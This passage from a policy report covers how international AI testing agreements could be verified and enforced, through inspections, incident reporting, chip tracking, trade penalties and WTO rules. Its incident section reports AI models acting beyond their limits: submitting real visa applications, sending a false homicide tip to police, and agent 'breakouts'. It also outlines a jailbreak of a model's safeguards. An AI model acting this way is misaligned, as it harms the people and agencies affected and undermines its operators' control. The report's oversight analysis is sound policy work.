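Some proposals for AI would copy this approach through jurisdictional certification, in which an international body certifies that a country's regulation meets a common standard, instead of certifying each company or model. This would suit the fast pace of AI development because findings about a regulator stay relevant when a new model becomes the most advanced. Auditors could check whether the regulator can get a model before the developer's own staff use it, whether it keeps complete logs, and who can change its reports.

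A good audit score doesn't show that the regulator got a particular decision right. The United States scored well above average in its 2007 audit, but a decade later its regulator certified the Boeing 737 MAX without properly understanding the software behind the plane's two later crashes. An AI regulator could similarly answer almost every audit question well and still misjudge the most important model. Auditors should therefore also trace who did each part of the work in a few recent evaluations.

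### Nuclear inspectors

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires countries without nuclear weapons to declare their nuclear material and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check it. Inspectors compare a facility's records with what they count, weigh and sample, and they leave seals and cameras behind. They aim to notice in time if a country diverts enough material for a bomb (8 kilograms in the case of plutonium). The IAEA reports its conclusions on each country every year, and its board can refer a violation to the UN Security Council.

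Inspections exposed a false declaration by North Korea. In 1992 the government said it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, but the inspectors' samples suggested it had done so several times. The IAEA asked to visit two undeclared sites, North Korea refused, and in 1993 the agency's board reported the country to the Security Council. The inspectors could not establish how much plutonium was missing, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006.

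Inspectors missed a much larger programme in Iraq. In the 1980s Iraq worked secretly on enriching uranium, partly at a site where the IAEA regularly checked the declared material. The scale of the programme became clear only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, under which countries declare more of their activities and give inspectors access to more places. The protocol is voluntary, and some countries have not accepted it.

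AI chips resemble nuclear material in some ways. They are physical objects that few companies can make, and training a frontier model takes a great many of them. But the trained model is a file that anyone with access can copy, and inspectors can't detect it by swabbing a building, as they can with nuclear material.

The treaty is also an awkward precedent for the United States and China, the two main home states of frontier developers, because both are among the five nuclear powers it exempts from full inspection. A closer precedent may be the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, under which American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's bases. Both sides wanted that treaty enough to accept inspections, but the inspectors were counting missiles, which reveals fewer secrets than examining a frontier model.

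### Incident reports

In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had sent 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department. Hoefer (2026) explains in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the model was supposed to fill in a practice form but found the real one online when the practice version failed to load. The department processed none of the applications.

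The Super Intelligence Force, the White House task force on AI, responded by demanding that all AI companies immediately disclose such incidents and repair the harm. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* reports that the task force called this a national security duty, not a voluntary step. The task force's leaders warned that late notification "will not be tolerated", but their statement specified no enforcement mechanism or penalties, according to TVN24's *AI znów poza kontrolą. Model składał wnioski wizowe i fałszywe zgłoszenie zabójstwa*.

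The October demand was closer to a warning than to a rule. The task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first formal meeting that week, according to a White House account cited in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). It put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of building a reporting system. Two days later the task force's head, Jay Clayton, said that it was considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*.

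National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes voluntary guidance, dated 16 October, in which NIST and two federal security agencies define what companies should report. A "control incident" occurs when an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator set. Hoefer points out that an incident counts even if it harms nobody outside the company. The guidance also covers near-misses, which create a foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident. The US–China incident channel could borrow these definitions, but it should add attacks in which a person directs the agent, which the guidance leaves to ordinary cybersecurity rules.

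Companies can report only what they notice. In July 2026 an Anthropic model sent a false tip about a homicide to the Philadelphia police. Hoefer reports that Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. A reporting deadline that runs from the day of discovery wouldn't count most of that delay, so an agreement would also have to require monitoring that finds incidents quickly. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that other AI companies disclosed agents' breakouts weeks or months late, and that some did so only after independent researchers had found them.

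Companies also have reasons not to disclose problems. OpenAI published its own framework for reporting misaligned behaviour in September 2026, along with six more incidents (Wheatley (2026), in *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*). Such disclosures can make a company look worse than a competitor that discloses nothing. Hoefer adds that a candid report could help a plaintiff or prosecutor prove what the company knew and when.

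In November the task force turned to incentives, but accounts differ on who would benefit. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, relaying Bloomberg, reports that the task force urged agencies to limit legal liability for 12 months so that AI companies would report serious incidents. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* instead describes relief for companies whose defences AI overwhelms. The difference matters because protecting a bank that reports an attack gives a developer no reason to admit that its agents carried it out.

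Aviation offers a possible compromise. American pilots can report their mistakes to a system that NASA runs, and the regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the pilot reports within ten days. The waiver doesn't cover crimes or accidents. An AI agreement could reduce the fine for a company that reports promptly, while still making it pay for any damage. It should also require the company's home state to pass serious reports to other members, since a report that only the home government sees does little to help other countries at risk.

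### Whistleblowers and embedded evaluators

Employees may know about a violation that their company or government hasn't reported. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider whistleblower programmes simple and ready to use but are unsure how well they would work, because this depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Scher and Thiergart (2024) are more optimistic in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expecting both whistleblowing and staff interviews to be effective.

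A violation is more likely to be reported when more people know about it. If each person who knows has a 1% chance of reporting it, independently of the others, the chance of at least one report is about 10% for a group of 10 and 63% for a group of 100. Real decisions aren't independent, since everyone on a frightened or loyal team may stay silent. A government behind the violation can also punish whistleblowers, so they would need somewhere safe to report to and possibly somewhere safe to live.

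Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company over a long period instead of testing one finished model. The news agency ANI reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had committed to accepting them and that Sam Altman had pledged OpenAI would do the same. By December OpenAI had announced that it was allowing "at least some form of embedded evaluators", according to thezvi's newsletter *AI #197*.

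An evaluator who works inside the company every day could notice that a team had skipped a test or ignored a strange message in the logs. This is an advantage over METR's six-day investigation at OpenAI, which began after the damage. But when the arrangement is voluntary, the company decides what evaluators may see, and they may come to sympathise with the people they work beside. The US nuclear safety regulator stations inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant and limits how long each may stay at the same one. An AI agreement could copy both practices and give inspectors the right to report to other member countries without the company's approval.

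### Checks on chips and data centres

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, meant to catch violations even by a government determined to hide them. The layers are largely independent, so one could catch a violation that another missed. The proposal comes from a RAND working paper that draws on 18 expert interviews and has not been formally peer reviewed.

| Layer | What it could establish | How ready it is | What it would disclose |
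|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Which models and code the chips ran | Unsolved technical problems; insecure chips may need replacing | Records of the chips' activity, for confidential analysis |
| Taps on the network between chips | Whether the data passing between chips fits the declared work | Devices and analysis need development; some versions could fit existing chips | Traffic between chips, which may include code |
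| Sensors, for example on power use | Whether declared jobs explain all the computing in a data centre | Needs new sensors and a computing cluster that both sides trust | Power readings, plus the code and data of jobs that inspectors repeat |
| Whistleblower programmes | Any violation that staff know about | Could start soon | What staff report through a private channel |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistencies in what people say | Could start soon | Whatever staff reveal when questioned |
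| National intelligence | Potentially any violation, including hidden data centres | Already exists | Whatever an agency can collect, often without consent |

The hardware layers could rely on what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting. An operator keeps a register of what its chips did, inspectors confirm as much of it as they can, and the operator then shows that the remaining unexplained time is too short for a violation. Inspectors could confirm an entry by repeating part of the job in a data centre that both sides trust and comparing the results. They need to check only a sample of the register. If 5% of its segments are false, checking 50 at random has a 92% chance of finding at least one.

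Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips, which provide 72 million chip-hours in 30 days, and inspectors can account for 68 million of them. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip, the other 4 million chip-hours allow about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations. That is below the 10²⁵ threshold at which the EU presumes a model poses systemic risk, but two such months together exceed it. Inspectors would therefore have to add up the unexplained computing over time and across data centres, even when they can account for 94% of the total.

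All this assumes that inspectors know where the chips are. Scher and Thiergart think tracking chips is more reliable than searching for secret data centres, because so few companies make them. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if countries let them in. Alternatively, a chip could prove roughly where it is by answering signals from servers in known places. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 5 milliseconds must be within 750 kilometres of the server. Countries would reveal less this way than by allowing visits, but the chips would need better protection against tampering.

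Two governments could also check a safety evaluation without showing each other everything. Some AI chips can already run code in a sealed environment that neither side can see into. Both governments would approve the test code beforehand, and the system would confirm that the tested model was the one the developer trained or was using. Scher and Thiergart expect basic versions of this method soon but doubt that existing chips are secure enough against a well-resourced government. They also find that the vast majority of the approaches they cover need years of research.

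Baker and colleagues warn that verification could expose sensitive information, slow innovation and concentrate power, especially if the same device that monitors a chip can shut it down. They suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. Without such a rule, the United States and China would be unlikely to give each other access to their chips.

### Which claims inspectors could confirm

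Inspectors can confirm fairly easily that an institute ran a particular test. They need the complete logs, a digital fingerprint of the model's weights to show which version the institute used, and storage that the model couldn't alter. They could also estimate how much computing a declared data centre used, at first from records and visits and later from sensors. The amount of computing is a poor measure of danger, because newer models can match older ones with much less.

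Showing that a test was done well is much harder. An evaluator who makes little effort to draw out a dangerous ability may still leave accurate logs. Scher and Thiergart caution that evaluation science is too young for anyone to verify many important properties of a model, even if the security problems are solved. Other institutes can learn more from proficiency tests or from testing the model themselves.

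Showing that no undeclared model exists is harder still, as Iraq's secret programme illustrates. Chip tracking, intelligence and whistleblowers can make a large hidden project riskier, but none of them can rule one out. Baker and colleagues limit their hardware checks to projects that use thousands of chips for several months. A developer needs far less computing power to weaken a safeguard or give a tested model new tools, so outsiders would probably learn of such changes only from people inside the company. A check on computing would also have revealed little about the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI's chips were running a test that the company had approved.

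Countries will sometimes refuse to let inspectors look. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could treat refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself. Other members could then respond without first proving what the country was hiding.

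## Trade restrictions and chip controls as penalties

When other countries conclude that a member has broken an AI testing agreement or refused to allow checks, they need a way to penalize it. One option is to restrict trade, which governments have already done to enforce rules on ozone, money laundering and air safety.

### Refrigerators, banks and airlines

The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it. Members stopped importing CFCs, which destroy ozone, from non-members in 1990 and stopped exporting CFCs to them in 1993. They also banned imports of products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. A non-member could be exempted from the bans by showing that it followed the protocol's rules.

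Suppose a country saves $10 million a year by staying outside the treaty and earns $40 million a year from exporting refrigerators. It does better outside until members make up a quarter of its export market. Beyond that point it does better to join, and the remaining outsiders then lose another customer.

By 2009 every UN member had joined the Montreal Protocol. It is hard to say how much the trade restrictions contributed, since China and India joined only after rich countries agreed in 1990 to help pay developing countries' costs. South Korea is a better test because it took none of that money. It had been expanding its CFC production, yet it joined in 1992, and accounts of the decision usually cite the threat to its exports.

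Members also used trade restrictions against one of their own. When Russia said it would miss its 1996 deadline for ending CFC production, the others limited its exports of these chemicals and arranged financial help. Russia stopped production in 2000. Both the managerial and the enforcement school could cite this case as support.

Members of the Montreal Protocol also considered banning products made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFC solvents. They dropped the idea in 1993 because customs officers couldn't tell which boards had been cleaned that way. An AI agreement would have the same trouble with software written with the help of an untested model, so restrictions would have to apply to the model itself.

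A country on the FATF's "grey list" has promised to fix weaknesses in its money-laundering controls and faces extra monitoring. The FATF orders no sanctions against it, but foreign banks and investors may run more checks or stay away. In a 2021 IMF working paper, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold studied 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017 and estimated that grey-listing cut capital inflows by 7.6% of GDP on average. A drop in inflows of that size does not mean an equal loss of income.

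This is a very large effect for a list with no formal penalty, and some of it may have other causes, because countries are often already in trouble when they are listed. Kida and Paetzold used machine learning to choose which other influences to control for, but this can't account for causes missing from their data. An earlier study by Matthew Collin and colleagues measured bank payments instead and found a smaller effect. Listed countries received up to 10% fewer payments from abroad, and the number they sent didn't change.

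More recent experience suggests that individual cases vary a lot around the average. The United Arab Emirates was on the grey list from March 2022 to February 2024. According to UN figures, foreign direct investment there rose from about $21 billion in 2021 to $31 billion in 2023. It might have grown even faster without the listing, but the listing clearly did not drive investors out of a country where they expected to make money.

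The United States imposes a narrower penalty in aviation. Since 1992 the FAA has assessed whether foreign regulators meet international safety standards. If a regulator fails, its country's airlines may keep their existing flights to the United States but can't add new ones, and American airlines can't sell seats on those flights under their own flight numbers.

India lost the top rating in January 2014, largely because it had too few inspectors. Its cabinet approved 75 more that month, and India regained the rating in April 2015. Mexico lost the rating in May 2021 and regained it in September 2023, after changing its aviation law. Thailand lost it in December 2015, shortly after its national airline stopped flying to the United States, and took more than nine years to regain it. Three cases are weak evidence, but they are consistent with the idea that countries act faster when their airlines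 stand to lose business.

The freeze on growth would suit frontier AI quite well. If a country's testing institute fell below the agreed standard, that country's developers could keep serving foreign customers with older models but could not launch new ones abroad until the institute improved. Customers would still have the tools they already relied on, and developers would feel the penalty quickly because leads at the frontier don't last long.

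### Eighteen days without Fable

In June 2026 the US government showed how fast it can cut off foreign access to a model. On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against use in hacking, and Mythos 5, for selected partners, had fewer. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that on 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. The next day, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either model without a licence, and warned of civil and criminal penalties (Herrera and Nolan, 2026).

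The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably tell which of its users were American, so it switched both models off for everyone. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and both models were offline by 10 p.m.

The administration and Anthropic disagree about the warning the company received. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official claims that the administration spent hours that Friday trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic says the company got a call at 1 p.m. with a 90-minute deadline and no details of the threat.

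The government and Anthropic also disagree about the reasons for the directive. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the government's case as David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, presented it. Sacks said the jailbreak turned Fable into a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic refused to fix the problem or pull the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the technique was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that it had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that other public models could also find.

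Officials gave reporters further reasons. Some suspected that people in China had gained access to Mythos. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) cites an Anthropic spokesperson who said the White House never raised this with the company. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that other officials complained Anthropic had failed to "honor" Trump's June order on AI, although that order only invites companies to cooperate. Herrera and Nolan add that the National Security Agency had been pushing for emergency controls even before Fable's release. Anthropic had given about 50 organisations access to Mythos beyond the 111 that the administration had approved, and officials suspected one of the additions, a South Korean telecoms company, of ties to China.

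*Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that some observers saw the order as punishment because Anthropic was also fighting the Pentagon in court over its place on a supplier blacklist. The government could have had several of these motives at once. But the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* argues that, if Fable's safeguards were easy to defeat, the risk could have been large enough to justify intervention with any other technology.

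The legal basis was thin. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Such letters usually concern named foreign buyers of chips or chipmaking equipment. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that the letter cites two authorities. The first lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second covers exports at risk of reaching military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, so it is poorly suited to a ban that applied to Canadians.

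It is also doubtful that using a model counts as exporting it. A user sends a question and gets an answer but never receives the weights. Commerce had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export, and a bill to extend its powers to remote access was still before Congress. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the government's best reply, that rivals can copy a model's abilities by training their own on its answers. But export rules don't treat ordinary software as a release of its source code just because a skilled person could reconstruct the code with a lot of work. Rozenshtein was more willing to call the framework plausible, though he wrote before Bloomberg published the letter. A customer, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June, and the government lifted the order a week later.

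Most evidence about the testing before the reversal comes from Anthropic. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company tried the reported technique on weaker models, and several, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. In the one case where Fable had written code to exploit a flaw, every model Anthropic tested could do the same. Anthropic then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers, which it says blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also led to more refusals of harmless coding requests.

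According to Anthropic, CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI thought highly of the old ones, it is unclear why the government had to withdraw the model. Anthropic also promised more early access for government testers, faster warnings about jailbreaks, and computing power for government research. The government had just issued an order asking for voluntary cooperation, and it got more cooperation by shutting off the company's best product.

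On 26 June Commerce let selected American organisations use Mythos again. It dropped the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable came back the next day. Anthropic was still negotiating access for Mythos's foreign partners, so some foreign organisations that used it to find and fix flaws in their own software waited longer than American ones. Other customers lost the newest model for about 18 days but kept older ones such as Claude Opus 4.8. Legion, an American company with developers in Canada, called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" in its lawsuit, according to CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access*. Nobody seems to have added up the losses across all customers.

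The government went from a phone call to a worldwide shutdown in little more than a day, while the EU still hadn't opened formal proceedings in early December over incidents from the summer. That speed is encouraging for a penalty regime, but the process was poor. Anthropic had no published standard to meet, no written evidence to answer and no hearing before the order took effect. Eighteen days is over a third of a typical lead at the frontier, so an appeal afterwards could not have undone the damage. An agreement could allow immediate suspensions but require the government to give the developer its evidence within a day or two and an independent panel to review the decision within, say, a week.

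Foreign governments had no part in this. Britain's AISI had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, but British users lost access along with everyone else. CEPA, a Washington think tank, reports that a European Commission spokesperson said the case underlined Europe's need for technological sovereignty. At that month's G7 summit, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick proposed giving "trusted partners" privileged access to the best models. Washington could withdraw that access at any time, perhaps over a dispute unrelated to safety.

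### Chips as leverage

The United States could also restrict access to chips as a penalty, mainly against countries without an advanced chip industry. It has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Before November 2026, exporters needed licences to send these chips to about 40 countries, or to any company anywhere with a Chinese headquarters or parent, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). But a Chinese company could still rent time on American chips in somebody else's data centre.

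The Commerce Department tried to close this gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if the supplier knows the centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies from China or other restricted countries. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rule can also apply to chips already installed abroad if a data centre starts renting them to such customers. If the data centre won't give a supplier enough information about its customers, the government presumes the supplier knew. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports a 90-day transition period.

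The limit equals the maximum output of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At the speed assumed earlier for checking data centres (4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip), 750 chips would need almost 13 months to reach the EU's 10²⁵ threshold, and about seven years to match Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5. The limit therefore makes it hard to train a frontier model. A company could still rent smaller amounts of computing power from several unconnected data centres, which would help it run models it already has.

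If a country tolerates evasion, the rule also lets Commerce penalize its government by restricting imports from the country or blacklisting companies. This resembles the pressure the Montreal Protocol puts on non-members, except that one country writes the rule and judges who has broken it.

Companies have found ways around past chip controls. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) explains that the United States extended its licence requirements to 43 countries in October 2023 because buyers were routing chips to China through third countries. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Chinese companies could also legally rent chips through cloud services, which was perhaps more important than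 smuggling. In ChinaTalk's *AI Diffusion Export Controls*, recorded in January 2025, the analyst Dylan Patel said ByteDance, TikTok's owner, was a top customer of Oracle's and Google's clouds. He also said Malaysia had been adding about three gigawatts of data centres over a few years, partly for Chinese companies.

Chinese companies have also found substitutes. Huawei makes its own AI chips, and the US government took them seriously enough to warn in May 2025 that using them anywhere might break American export rules (Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*). DeepSeek has nearly matched GPT-5 with far less computation. The chip controls have clearly not stopped Chinese developers from building capable models, and CEPA sees a growing view in Washington that the controls have underdelivered. That view may be too harsh, because Chinese developers might trail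 by less than seven months if they could buy all the chips they wanted.

Using chips to enforce a testing agreement with China has a more basic difficulty. In the compliance condition, the penalty F is the difference between what happens to a country that cheats and what happens to one that complies. If the United States refuses to sell China its best chips either way, F is zero. To create a penalty, it would have to sell China some chips it would rather withhold, and be ready to stop if China cheated. Trump showed some willingness to sell in December 2025, when he said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. But many American officials would probably object to selling chips that could help the Chinese army, even in exchange for better safety tests.

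China could also retaliate in a dispute about AI testing by restricting exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. In September 2025 the United States extended its export restrictions to companies at least half-owned by firms on its blacklists, and the following month China announced sweeping controls on rare earths. After trade talks, both governments suspended their measures for a year. The American suspension ran until 10 November 2026, according to *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year* (Swanson, 2025).

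The United States has tried to bring allies into its supply-chain policy through Pax Silica, an initiative it launched in December 2025 with partners including Japan, South Korea and Australia. In November 2026 it signed the San Francisco Declaration with nine participants: Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. VOA reports that the signatories agreed to work together against economic coercion and the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology. China's foreign ministry replied that it opposed closed and exclusive groupings.

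The declaration has no role yet in enforcing safety tests, and two countries whose help would be needed to restrict chips as a penalty have not signed it. The Netherlands is home to ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan is home to TSMC, which manufactures most of Nvidia's chips. Washington also treats the signatories unequally. The day after the State Department announced the declaration, Commerce released the November rule, which requires licences for chips going to Singapore and the Emirates, with some exceptions. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that Israeli chip designers cannot qualify for the rule's "authorized" status. Partners may hesitate to help punish a third country if they could later be punished the same way.

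### Would the WTO allow it?

A trade penalty for inadequate safety testing would probably break a WTO rule, so a government would have to rely on an exception. GATT Article XI, for example, bans most restrictions on exports of goods, including chips.

GATT Article XX exempts measures "necessary to protect human, animal or plant life or health", among others. GATS Article XIV has a similar exception for services and adds one for public order, which applies only when there is a genuine and sufficiently serious threat to a fundamental interest of society. Under both treaties, a country must not discriminate unjustifiably between countries in similar conditions or use safety as a pretext for protecting its own industry.

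Two American cases show how these tests work. The United States banned shrimp from countries that didn't require their fishing boats to protect sea turtles. In 1998 WTO judges accepted the ban's aim under an exception for conserving natural resources, but ruled against how the United States had applied it, because it had insisted on essentially its own method and had negotiated seriously with some countries but not others. The United States then offered to negotiate more widely and to accept programmes of comparable effectiveness, and in 2001 the judges upheld the ban. In 2005 the judges accepted that a US ban on internet gambling could be necessary to protect public morals, but ruled against the United States because it hadn't shown that the ban also applied to American companies taking remote bets on horse races.

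A country that blocked a dangerous foreign model would have a decent defence under GATT Article XX if it held its own developers to the same tests, accepted equivalent foreign tests, and had first tried to negotiate. Stopping chip exports to a country with inadequate testing would be harder to defend, because chips are only indirectly linked to the danger. The exporting country would have to show that a less restrictive measure, such as blocking the untested model, would not be enough.

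Governments usually defend chip controls under GATT Article XXI, which lets a country take action that "it considers necessary" for its essential security. The action must also fall into a listed category, such as supplies for a military establishment or measures taken during war or another "emergency in international relations". The United States maintains that each country alone decides when this exception applies, but WTO panels disagree. In a 2019 case between Ukraine and Russia, a panel held that it could check whether an emergency existed, though it gave governments wide discretion over how to respond. In 2022 another panel rejected the American security defence of tariffs on steel and aluminium because it found no such emergency.

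A missed safety test would rarely amount to an emergency in international relations, but a breach that let another country's army use a model for large cyberattacks might. So might a state's refusal to stop an attack by agents on its territory.

Importing countries would have even weaker grounds for challenging something like the Fable order. The GATS mostly limits barriers that a country raises against foreign suppliers. It has no general ban on withholding a service from foreign customers, so a home state that cuts them off may not need an exception.

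Negotiators could avoid much of this uncertainty by writing the permitted penalties into the AI agreement and having members promise not to challenge them at the WTO. For restrictions on countries outside the agreement, members could ask the WTO for a waiver, as countries that restrict trade in conflict diamonds did successfully in 2003. No country has challenged the Montreal Protocol's trade rules at the WTO, perhaps because nearly every country with an interest in doing so had joined the protocol.

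### Penalties against the strongest states

The main objection to trade penalties is that they work on countries that need something from the others, and the countries that develop frontier AI need relatively little. The United States has both the leading developers and the leading chip designers. If a testing agreement's penalties hurt Canada or Singapore but not the United States or China, it would punish the countries least likely to release a dangerous frontier model.

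The precedents support this objection. The FATF gave the United States its lowest grade in 2016 for failing to make companies disclose their real owners, but did not put the country on the grey list. Ukraine asked several times for Russia to be blacklisted after the 2022 invasion, but the FATF suspended Russia's membership instead.

The United States depends on other countries for parts of the chip supply chain, including Dutch machines, Taiwanese factories and South Korean memory chips. Those suppliers could severely slow American AI development if they acted together, but they almost certainly won't. Taiwan and South Korea rely on the United States for their defence, and American law already reaches many foreign-made chips and machines that contain or depend on American technology. According to CEPA, American lawmakers have also proposed extending US restrictions on Dutch and Japanese chipmaking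 machines without those countries' agreement.

Restricting access to customers is a more realistic way to apply pressure, because it targets the developer instead of the government. The EU can already fine companies and restrict their models. If the EU, Britain, Japan and Canada all refused a model until it had passed an agreed test, its developer would have a strong reason to arrange the test even if Washington didn't care. The threat of refusal is more credible for a new model than for one that people already use. Customers who miss a launch keep their existing tools, as Anthropic's customers kept Opus 4.8, while the developer loses sales during its short time in the lead. The importing countries would therefore have to act before their banks and hospitals had built systems around the model.

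A market ban doesn't affect a model that a developer uses only inside the company or gives to its own government, and it can't recall published weights. A government that thinks the AI race will be decisive may also accept lost sales abroad to win it.

China can put direct pressure on the United States, as the dispute over blacklisted firms' subsidiaries showed, and the United States can do the same to China. In principle, each could punish the other for breaching a testing agreement. But the same measures also serve their economic rivalry, so each would suspect the other of inventing safety violations to gain a trade advantage. An independent finding of fact before either side acts would reduce that risk, if both would accept one.

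Only the US government can impose the most effective penalty on an American developer. The Fable order showed that it can stop a leading company within hours, without help from any other country. An agreement could require a developer's home state to suspend its model when an agreed panel finds that the developer broke the testing rules. That would work only while the home state wanted the agreement to survive, and in the United States it would need a firmer legal basis than the June letter. The November rule has even removed the only item on the US control list that covered model weights, an item the government had never enforced. Rozenshtein argues that Congress would have to set standards and a defined process if the government wants the power to switch models on and off. Foreign governments also have an interest in such a law, because without it they could not rely on the United States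 to stop dangerous models and allow safe ones.

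## Settling disputes, suspending recognition and leaving an agreement

A government that faces a complaint about its testing will usually deny fault, so the members of an AI agreement need a way to decide who is right. At the WTO, for example, governments brought nearly 500 disputes in its first 20 years and settled about half of them in talks, according to the WTO's *Resolving disputes* (2015).

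### A WTO dispute, stage by stage

Suppose country B bans country A's kettles and A thinks the ban breaks trade rules. A must first ask B for talks. If the talks fail, A can request a panel, usually three experts whom the two sides choose together. B can block the panel only once. The panel reads both sides' arguments, holds hearings, consults scientists if it needs to, and issues a report. Either side can appeal on points of law.

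The WTO's members then adopt the report unless all of them, including the winner, agree to reject it. The WTO's *A unique contribution* explains that under the old GATT, the loser could block a ruling alone. If B loses, it gets a "reasonable period of time" to change its rule. If it misses the deadline, the two sides discuss compensation, such as lower tariffs on other goods that A sells. If they can't agree, A can ask for permission to retaliate, usually by raising tariffs on B's goods. If B disputes the amount of retaliation, arbitrators set it.

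The official time limits allow about a year for a case, or 15 months with an appeal, plus the time to comply. The Cato Institute's *Trade Justice Delayed Trade Justice Denied* compared these limits with practice up to 2019, and most of the figures below come from it.

| Stage | Time limit or target | In practice |
|---|---|---|
| Talks | 60 days | Some have gone on for a decade |
| Panel, from creation to public report | 9 months | 365 to 1,117 days in the ten latest cases |
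| Appeal | 60 to 90 days | 117 to 170 days in ten cases from 2015 on |
| Time to comply | 15 months as a guideline | 11½ months on average when an arbitrator set it |
| Arbitration on retaliation | 60 days after the compliance deadline | 60 days in the beef hormones case |

*Busier than ever* (2018) attributes the delays to more complex cases and a shortage of staff. A recent case took even longer. In 2019 the EU complained about American duties on Spanish olives. It won, but the United States did not comply. In October 2025 an arbitrator set the retaliation at $13.64 million a year (MLex's *WTO arbitrator rules against US Commerce in ripe olives case* (2025)).

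### Beef with hormones

In 1989 the EU began enforcing a ban on beef from cattle treated with growth hormones, which American farmers use widely. A WTO panel ruled against the ban in 1997 because the EU had not based it on a risk assessment. The EU had until 13 May 1999 to comply but kept the ban.

The United States asked to retaliate against $202 million of European exports a year, while the EU put the damage at $53 million at most. In the WTO's *European Communities* (1999), the arbitrators reached their own figure by estimating how much more the United States would sell each year if the EU had lifted the ban by the deadline.

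| | High-quality beef | Edible offal |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly sales without the ban | 11,500 tonnes × 92% × $5,342 = $56.5m | 65,568 tonnes × 81.6% × $1,689 = $90.4m |
| Minus sales despite the ban | $23.9m | $1.8m |
| Minus 5% for offal used in pet food | – | $4.4m |
| Lost trade | $32.7m | $84.1m |

The 11,500 tonnes was an EU import quota that American and Canadian farmers shared, and the arbitrators expected Americans to fill 92% of it. For offal, they started with pre-ban sales and subtracted 18.4% because Europeans were eating less of it. The total came to $116.8 million a year.

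The United States claimed another $20.1 million for sales it would have gained from advertising, but the arbitrators rejected this as too speculative. They also counted no losses from the ten years before the deadline. They held that WTO retaliation must not exceed the lost trade, so it cannot be punitive.

The EU kept its ban on hormone-treated beef even after the United States put 100% duties on selected European foods. The duties hurt exporters of those foods, while European consumer groups and many cattle farmers supported the ban, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S.-EU Beef Hormone Dispute*. In 2008 a further WTO ruling let the EU keep its ban and the United States keep its duties.

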